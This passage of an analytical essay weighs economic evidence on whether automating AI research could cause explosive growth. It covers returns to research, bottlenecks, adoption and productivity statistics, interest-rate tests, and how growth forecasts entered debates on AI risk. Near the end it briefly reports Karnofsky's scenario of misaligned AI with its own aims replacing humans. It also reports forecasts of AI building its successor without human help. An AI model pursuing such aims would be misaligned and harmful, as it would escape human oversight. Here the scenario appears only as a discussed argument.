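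The estimates are very uncertain. For language models the central figure is 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is about 1.3, with a range that extends down to 0.73, and the third subfield's range starts at 0.38. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Only the range for language models lies entirely above one, though language models are also the most relevant case.

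Chan and colleagues averaged the three estimates to calculate how quickly training efficiency would improve after full automation. It now doubles about every 4.5 months. On their figures, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation sets λ at 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at one and *r* unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years instead of one and a half, so the choice of λ matters little.

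The value of *r* matters far more. Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07. With λ again at one, a tenfold speed-up would take more than seven years and require about 50 doublings of efficiency, or an improvement of about a quadrillion times. Software would probably reach some physical limit long before that. An *r* slightly above one is therefore enough for an explosion in the equation but may not produce one in practice.

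The published estimates may be too high, because AI companies were buying many more chips during the same years and some software improvements are useful only on a large scale. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. A company with a fixed number of chips could not count on repeating the larger gain.

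Other omissions bias the estimates downwards. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. Nobody has measured how large these biases are, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 is a reason to take an explosion seriously but a poor basis for predicting when one would happen.

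### What has to hold before full automation

The estimates of *r* apply to a company that no longer needs human researchers. Tadepalli instead asks what must happen while people still do some of the work, and finds two requirements, neither of which can make up for the other. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human tasks will hold back the rest. It also has to become cheaper to run quickly enough, or the company will only be spreading the same chips over more tasks.

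Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli also estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks, and on that estimate each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The requirement on the speed of automation then comes out at 3.45, where anything above one is enough. The requirement on running costs comes out at 1.07.

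Tadepalli then varied the inputs 200,000 times within the published ranges, and both requirements held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much the sources disagree. Running costs were the tighter limit in 80% of cases. On this analysis, the price of running models at a given level of performance is more informative than what new models can do, which gets most of the public attention.

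Cunningham and colleagues look for a sign that the acceleration has already begun. They use Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

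The engineers probably exaggerated. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4%. But the 15% threshold assumes that *r*, the return to research, is one. If *r* were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the reported gain would be just enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising, as one would expect if AI has moved from completing lines of code to running experiments. Their conclusion that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way is reasonable, but there is little reason to be confident that it will still hold next year.

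### Adding chips and money

So far this section has treated the number of chips as fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets it grow and combines two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

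Neither loop has to be strong enough alone. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the loops' strengths add up, and their sum has to exceed one. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out by itself, but would be enough if extra revenue, spent on chips and data, added another 0.4. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

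As with Roodman's curve, a prediction of infinite output means that the model stops being accurate at some earlier point. The six-year figure also depends on AI already doing all software research, the condition that sceptics doubt.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, gives rough odds for three loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% to better chip technology and 80% to producing more chips. The loops most likely to work are also slow, because factories and power supplies take years to build. An acceleration that relied on them would give regulators, unions and competitors much more time to respond than one in software.

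A company might also benefit from its rivals' discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does, provided improvements spread between companies. Estimates for one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Experiments, data and time

Automated researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, an explosion on a fixed number of chips is impossible. Better software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for models by the same proportion. But small experiments already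 predict some large-scale results, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

Buying more chips brings back the obstacles that Dourado described in housing and energy, because the chips need data centres. Local planning decisions can therefore delay AI research as well as housing. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

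Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this limit by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from those that succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Biologists have no comparably quick way to find out whether a drug works.

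The time each cycle of research takes could also limit acceleration. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of efficiency would take only about two weeks, so developers could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. They would have to keep improving existing models or find a much faster way to train new ones.

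*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. This is a good reason to distrust any growth model that ends in infinite output, but it does little to rule out very fast progress. Suppose a new AI model arrives every three months and multiplies efficiency first by 2, then by 4, 8 and 16. After a year, efficiency would be about 1,000 times as high, even though the cycles had not become shorter. However, each generation of AI researchers would have to achieve a larger improvement than the last, without help from the model it was building.

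### One slow step in research

Ben Jones makes the sceptics' case most clearly in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and applies the weak-link logic that economists apply to the whole economy. In his main example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which do half the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do just half of the machines' tasks, and the rest still required equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go 44% faster.

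Much larger gains require AI to take over the researchers' own tasks. Jones's formula gives these results for the same laboratory:

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become ten times as productive | Speed-up if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | No limit |

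A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until AI does about half of what researchers now do, however well it performs the tasks it takes on. Jones also expects the initial gains to fade in most fields as the easier discoveries run out.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about 0.5. But they compared teams that differed in their people rather than laboratories that differed in their machines, so the figure may not apply to AI.

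Jones writes that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics or software design. He expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, lists almost the same fast and slow fields, although it predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

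Its main argument for that speed is that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Jones's table shows why this may not be enough. If the extra thinking goes into only a quarter of the researchers' tasks, even an infinite amount of it makes research four times as fast, not ten.

AI research lies between mathematics and drug development. Most of it happens on computers, and its results are often easy to measure, but it needs large experiments. The high estimates of *r* apply once AI has taken over all the work, while Jones's low ceilings apply as long as a substantial share of it still needs people or equipment. The two therefore conflict over AI research only if that share will stay large.

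### What AI could do by late 2026

That share has been shrinking quickly. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. By Jones's formula, automating a quarter of researchers' tasks could speed up research at most fourfold. If automation continued at the same rate for another year or two, that ceiling would matter much less.

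METR's measurements also support this. Time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but Chan and colleagues report that they have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take a skilled person several months.

However, success on test tasks doesn't always make real work faster. A task with a clear answer is easier to automate than a decision about which project to start. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can solve. In Tadepalli's model, the faster doubling time changes little because the cost of running AI was already the tighter limit.

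AI has also begun to do research itself. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone found better solutions to a problem in AI safety than human experts had. Another system proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which, in 64% of cases, its Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than people did, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025.

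These results are evidence that AI can do more than carry out research that people have planned. They also fit Jones's view that the gains will be largest where thinking makes up nearly all the work, since none of them required a laboratory.

In laboratory sciences, the gains depend more on people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research finding that AI speeds up drug discovery, but mostly for drugs of medium novelty and for companies that know the field well enough to filter out false positives.

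A laboratory spends time and money testing each false positive. If AI only produces more candidates, testing can therefore remain the slow step.

Counts of published papers suggest a larger effect. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a study of the natural sciences in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. The gap in output may exist because ambitious researchers adopted AI sooner, and discoveries may not have increased in proportion to papers.

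### From faster research to a faster economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI improve its own software, from "broad" ones, which raise output elsewhere. The software loop needs only narrow abilities. A company's AI could keep getting better at optimising code, and so at making its successor more efficient, without learning to run a warehouse or calm a frightened patient. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid advances in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier work.

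A large speed-up in some fields of science would raise overall growth by much less. If TFP grows by 1% a year, and a fifth of that comes from fields where AI makes research ten times as fast, TFP growth would rise to 2.8%. The extra 1.8 points are more than three times what Cowen expects AI to add, but still far below explosive growth. The Baumol effect would also reduce them as the fast fields' products became cheap.

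Explosive growth needs machines to produce goods as well as ideas. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could fully automate production, including making more machines. Automated research would bring this rise sooner, but might not be enough without automated production. This fits the low value of *r* for the economy as a whole.

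People who expect the economy to follow can reasonably answer that AI better than human researchers could work on robots, cheaper energy and other ways to make production less dependent on people. But Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Cowen and Patel were already arguing about how long these steps would take, and evidence from AI laboratories can't settle that question.

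Even forecasts about AI research alone differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions, estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The questions differ, since AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, and neither is about the wider economy.

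Erdil expects a longer wait than Clark, although he co-wrote one of the main arguments for explosive growth. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040, seven years after the bet between Moll and MacAskill ends.

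## What adoption, productivity and market data show so far

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers have enough statistics to begin checking how fast AI is spreading outside the laboratories. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review them in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They find enormous investment in data centres, fast but mostly shallow adoption, and small effects on jobs and productivity.

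They nevertheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. In their view, it resembles general purpose technologies such as electricity because it spreads widely, leads to other inventions and keeps improving. Readers on either side of the growth dispute can therefore accept their paper as evidence that the gains have not arrived yet.

### Growth from building data centres

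Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to the Fed paper. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports these figures and a Morgan Stanley forecast that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027. Data centres and their equipment now account for about 2.5% of American GDP, whereas the best policy in Epoch AI's simulation was to invest 24% of world output in AI.

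The US economy has meanwhile grown quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth between July and September at an annual rate of 4.3%, or about 1.1% over the three months, up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the previous quarter. The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. That first estimate showed investment in information processing equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4%, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

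Spending on data centres adds much less to American GDP than the headline totals, because statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $25 million.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Fed's model of the economy to estimate the total effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). He compares the economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of it went on imports, and the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% since mid-2024, or a little over 0.1 percentage points a year. Carollo and colleagues put the import share at about half, which would make the direct contribution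 about 0.65% of GDP, still a small part of two years' growth.

The boom in AI companies' shares has added about as much to GDP as construction has, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that the two together have raised GDP by about 0.6%. None of that increase comes from people using AI to get more done. If both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

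The construction also competes with other projects. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1% since 2023–24, and construction outside data centres, power and housing fell 13% in the past year. The AI industry has also run into the kind of bottleneck that Cowen expects to slow other industries. Some buyers of gas turbines now wait more than five years, up from two.

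The economist Dean Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after decades of decline (Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). This runs against Erdil and Besiroglu's expectation that falling computer prices would make digital workers cheaper. But Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If hardware prices rise by 13% while efficiency triples, the cost of a given AI ability still falls by about 62%.

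For now, AI mostly adds to demand. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, expects it to keep pushing prices up in the near term and to lower inflation modestly within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from 18% to 78%. The low figure is the Census Bureau's for the end of 2025, reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries found 69%, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

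Part of the gap comes from how surveys weight firms. Suppose there are 95 small firms with five employees each and five large ones with 1,000 each. If 15% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of workers. Weighting can't be the whole explanation, though, because even among businesses with more than 250 employees, only about 30% told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to a speech by the Fed governor Michael Barr (World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*). The wording of the survey questions also matters.

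Surveys of workers are more consistent. Allen reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. Barr cites research finding that AI spread through workplaces after ChatGPT's release about as fast as computers did after IBM launched its PC in 1981. So the first stage of diffusion has been fast but not unprecedented.

Use is much shallower than these figures suggest. Only about 10% of workers use AI every day, according to 金融界's summary of the Fed paper. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance, and relatively rarely in research and development. Its limited use in research matters for the ideas feedback loop, because AI can speed up invention across the economy only if companies use it to invent things. AI laboratories are an exception, but they are a very small part of the economy.

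Cowen can cite the 10% figure, and his opponents can cite the 41%. Most of the gains may still lie ahead, as they did when factories first installed electric motors. Carollo and colleagues think firms will have to reorganise around AI to get lasting gains, which takes longer than buying subscriptions.

### The productivity pickup

Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that it grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is slightly more than Cowen expects AI to add to growth, but that alone doesn't show that his forecast has already come true.

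Carollo and colleagues think AI did not cause the rise in productivity growth, mainly because the rise began before generative AI had spread far enough. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) date the improvement from late 2022, when hardly any firm had used ChatGPT, let alone reorganised around it. They also found that industries that use more AI have seen faster productivity growth, but that a small set of industries accounts for most of the national gain and AI adoption explains little of it.

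Average productivity can also rise because the mix of workers changes, even if no one gets better at their job. If restaurants lay off staff while software companies keep theirs, output per hour goes up because a smaller share of the remaining hours is in low-paid work. Syverson thinks such effects largely explain a jump in productivity during the pandemic that later reversed. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* considers immigration and temporary work as explanations for the recent pickup, and these could also have changed the mix of workers.

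If the 10% of workers who use AI every day get 10% more done, and nobody else gains anything, output per hour would be roughly 1% higher than without AI. That would have added just under 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since late 2022, or nearly half of the pickup. Nobody knows whether daily users gain that much. The industry data suggest a smaller effect, but they can't rule out a couple of tenths of a point.

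Some economists read the data more optimistically. *Q1 2026*, a review published by Britain's Productivity Institute, argues that a productivity revival has begun and that a few large firms that lead in using AI are seeing early benefits. It puts the trend in American productivity growth at 2.5%, the strongest since the boom that ended in 2005. Furman sees signs of a small gain from AI "if you squint". James Pethokoukis, a writer on technology and progress at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts the Fed's finding but expects the gains to come (Pethokoukis, 2026, in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*).

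Quarterly figures can support almost any view. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8%. In the third quarter the rate was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government calculated that figure before it raised its estimate of GDP, so it will probably revise the figure up.

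Employment has changed most for the young. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite found that after large language models appeared, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older colleagues and people in less exposed jobs. This was mainly because firms hired fewer young workers. The affected occupations are too small a part of the labour market to noticeably affect national employment. If employers are right to hire fewer beginners, AI is already replacing some labour, as the explosive-growth argument requires, but only in simple, well-defined tasks.

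### Evidence from workplaces

Randomised trials can measure AI's effect more directly than national statistics. In 2025 METR, which also measures AI's time horizons, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, it decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it, though they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

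That slowdown is out of date because the programmers were using models from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who had been in the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR therefore concluded in February 2026 that the true gain was probably larger than it had measured.

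AI has therefore spread so fast in programming that researchers can hardly find anyone willing to work without it. In the first trial, the programmers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points even after finishing the work, which is a good reason to be wary of the fourfold gain that engineers at Anthropic reported. Executives may make the same mistake. In a survey of American firms reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

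Other workplaces show moderate benefits. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced, group by group, an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied a wider range of work by linking surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time, but two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers detected no effect on earnings or hours.

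These results are compatible because answering customers is most of a support agent's job, while teachers and accountants do many things that a chatbot barely helps with. Saved time also raises output only if people use it productively.

Radiology has changed far more slowly than programming. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Deena Mousa reported in 2025 in *Works in Progress*, a magazine close to the progress studies movement, that American regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet training programmes had offered a record number of places. Most models detect only one kind of problem, many perform worse in a hospital they weren't trained on, and radiologists spend much of their day talking to patients and other doctors. Insurers and regulators are also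 reluctant to let software make a diagnosis alone.

Models that can handle any scan would remove some of these obstacles. Mousa's example is good evidence that excelling at one task is not enough to replace a profession, but weaker evidence about systems that can learn the whole job. It shows that Dourado has been right about health care so far.

### The test from interest rates

Unlike statistics about the past, interest rates depend on what people expect. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used them to assess whether investors believed in transformative AI. They argued that people save to have money when they will need it more. Someone who expects to be 14 times as rich in ten years has little reason to save now, since an extra $1,000 will hardly matter then, and someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save. If many people came to expect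 either, they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose people have no other reason to prefer money now, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If they expected ordinary growth of 2% a year, they would lend at a real rate of 2%. The table shows the ten-year real rate they would demand if they also thought there was some chance of ten years of 30% growth, or of human extinction before the loan was repaid.

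| Chance within ten years | Real rate if the risk is explosive growth | Real rate if the risk is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so high real interest rates would not show whether investors expected great prosperity or disaster, though low rates would be evidence against both. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred this test to one based on share prices because faster growth could push share prices either way. It raises companies' profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. Real rates were low in 2023, and the three researchers concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within the next 30 years.

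Rates have risen since then. The American government paid about 3.5% on ten-year loans in January 2023. Baker reports that the rate rose by roughly one percentage point in the year to October 2026, to around 5%. These rates are not adjusted for inflation. If lenders expect inflation to average 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%, far below what it would be if belief in a 50% chance of either outcome were widespread.

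A one-point rise matches the table's figure for a 10% chance, but there are more ordinary explanations. Baker says most observers blame the amount that AI companies are borrowing and spending, though he suspects that investors may just expect the Fed to keep its own rates higher. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also finds that data centres push rates up, though weak investment in housing partly offsets this. Heavy borrowing to build data centres raises rates even if no households expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

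Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by studying US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the reasoning of Chow and his colleagues, this would mean that investors had become less confident of rapid growth or less worried about catastrophe. The result is suggestive at most, because the sample included few releases and each may have disappointed people who expected an even better model.

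The test also faces objections in principle, including that investors may not have considered AI's potential effects. Pension funds and central banks buy bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI, and a small group of investors who expect large effects can't borrow enough to move the market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can profit by betting on higher rates. But extra money may be worth little to someone whom AI will soon make very rich or kill, so the bet is worthwhile mainly if other investors change their minds first.

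Another objection is that AI could make people save more. The calculation assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but a translator who fears that wages will collapse has a strong reason to save, even if the country as a whole becomes much richer. If most of the growth went to the owners of AI companies, people would want to own shares in those companies before the boom and might hold safe bonds in case they lost their jobs.

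Low interest rates in 2023 were good evidence that most investors didn't expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that neither would happen, since bond traders had no special knowledge of AI. Today's higher rates are harder to interpret, because the investment boom could have raised them even if investors' beliefs about the distant future hadn't changed.

### What GDP leaves out

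Some of AI's benefits never appear in GDP. If a million people each pay a lawyer $1,000 to draft a will, the lawyers add $1 billion to GDP. If a free chatbot then drafts the wills equally well, that $1 billion disappears from GDP, although everybody still has a will. The customers can spend the money on something else, and the lawyers can do other work, so total output may recover. But statisticians miss the gain from the free wills unless they record it as a fall in the price of a will from $1,000 to zero.

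Economists can estimate the value of free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Using this method, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave American consumers about $97 billion in benefits in 2024 beyond what they paid, or about 0.3% of GDP. That is as large as Furman's estimate for the data centre boom, but far too small to suggest that GDP figures are missing explosive growth.

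In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink if the technology becomes cheap and plentiful, while trust and human relationships become more valuable. She cites William Nordhaus's history of lighting. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century they had to work less than half a second. Yet generating electricity accounts for only about 2% of British GDP today, and printing for 0.5%.

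This is the Baumol effect again, so AI could change daily life enormously while growth stayed close to Cowen's forecast. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about health. If AI helped researchers add decades of healthy life, people might value that more than all its effects on output, but GDP would mainly include what they spent on treatment.

GDP can also make AI's economic benefits look larger than they are, because it counts new equipment without subtracting what wears out or becomes obsolete. A railway built in 1870 could still carry passengers in 1920, while an AI chip may need replacing within several years. Part of the spending on data centres will therefore soon go on replacing old chips, and GDP will overstate how well off the country is.

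### What would separate the forecasts by 2030

Most of today's evidence fits both views. A boom in data centres, rapid progress in AI models, widespread but shallow use, and fewer jobs for young programmers are all compatible with slow diffusion, but they could also come before explosive growth. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032, increasingly paid for with debt. Continued investment would show that investors remain confident, but many confident railway investors lost their money.

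GDP will be more informative, although small differences will be hard to see. If growth typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a four-year average is uncertain by about 0.75 points. By 2030, GDP alone will not show whether AI has added Cowen's half point or nothing. Growth of 15%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would be unmistakable within a year. The evidence below would help with the cases in between.

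| Evidence by 2030 | Slow diffusion | A move towards explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2–2.5% a year | Above 5% and rising |
| Where productivity improves | Mostly software, finance and professional services | Also hospitals, building sites and government offices |
| Companies' use of AI in research | Searching literature and writing code | Designing and running most experiments |
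| Investment outside data centres | Flat or falling as a share of GDP | Rising, as firms build robots, factories and power stations |
| Ten-year real interest rate | 1–3% | Above 5%, without a comparable rise in government borrowing |

The second row is probably the best early sign. Software productivity could rise tenfold without settling the dispute, because both sides expect AI to do well there. A hospital that treated twice as many patients with the same staff would surprise Cowen much more, and he has said that fast adoption by inefficient institutions would make him raise his estimate. A rise in investment outside data centres would matter almost as much, because an economy about to automate physical work would have to build an enormous number of machines. That investment is currently shrinking as a share of GDP.

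Two years of 15% growth would refute Cowen's forecast, but growth of 2.5% up to 2030 would refute only forecasts of an explosion this decade. Davidson and Erdil allow for much later dates, so they could reasonably keep most of their views after a disappointing 2030, as long as AI was still taking over new kinds of work.

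## How growth forecasts entered the argument about AI danger after 2022

The evidence on growth will probably stay inconclusive for several years, but neither community has waited for a clear answer before deciding how much to fear AI. Effective altruists were already using growth forecasts to judge the size and timing of AI's effects before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Progress economists had a growth forecast too, but they seldom gave it as a reason for calm. Tyler Cowen, who has written a good deal about the danger, relied mostly on other arguments.

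### What Open Philanthropy used growth for

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra expressed this definition as a growth rate in a draft report on when such AI might arrive. World growth had risen from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so she set the threshold at another tenfold increase, which today would mean 20–30% a year. Cotra said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that Open Philanthropy was interested in reducing the risk from AI of this kind. Its concern predated her growth figure, since by 2020 it had been funding work on AI safety for five years.

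Cotra defines transformative AI by how fast the economy would grow if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable. A system could meet that test while most hospitals and government offices ignored it and actual growth stayed at 3%. Cowen's doubts are largely about whether such places will adopt AI, so he and Cotra could agree that transformative AI existed in 2040 and still disagree about growth that year. (It is less clear whether a use that a regulator forbids counts as profitable.) Davidson quotes a shorthand version without the condition about profitable use, in which transformative AI "drives" growth to 20–30%.

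Davidson studied growth because, in his view, work on AI's risks deserves more funding if AI's effects will be large and come soon. A funder who thinks a technology might cause a catastrophe in 2135 can leave most of the work to later generations, which isn't possible if the expected date is 2035.

His report was also a check on Cotra's. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, which Davidson called very high for such an extraordinary claim. He concluded that economics offered no strong reasons to expect growth of 3% until 2100. Such reasons would have ruled out transformative AI this century, at least on the shorthand definition. His conclusion removed an objection to Cotra's dates but gave no reason to think that AI would be dangerous, and he added that explosive growth might turn out well or badly for people.

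### Karnofsky's most important century

Karnofsky took the argument much further in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained the expected acceleration by the same ideas feedback loop as Davidson did. He argued that the result might be a civilisation able to settle the galaxy, and that humans as we know them would then no longer be the main force in the world. Their successors might be "digital people" (detailed computer simulations of human minds) or misaligned AI (AI with its own aims, incompatible with human life). Karnofsky thought these successors could fix the character of their settlements for billions of years, which would give people alive today the last chance to influence the outcome.

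In 2021 he estimated the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

These claims sound fantastic, and Karnofsky says this kept him sceptical for years. Part of his answer is that ordinary growth can't last either. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size in 10,000 years, but the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. So growth must eventually slow down, collapse, or speed up and then hit a limit. This is a good reason not to treat the last century as normal, but it isn't a reason to expect the change by 2100 rather than in the year 4000.

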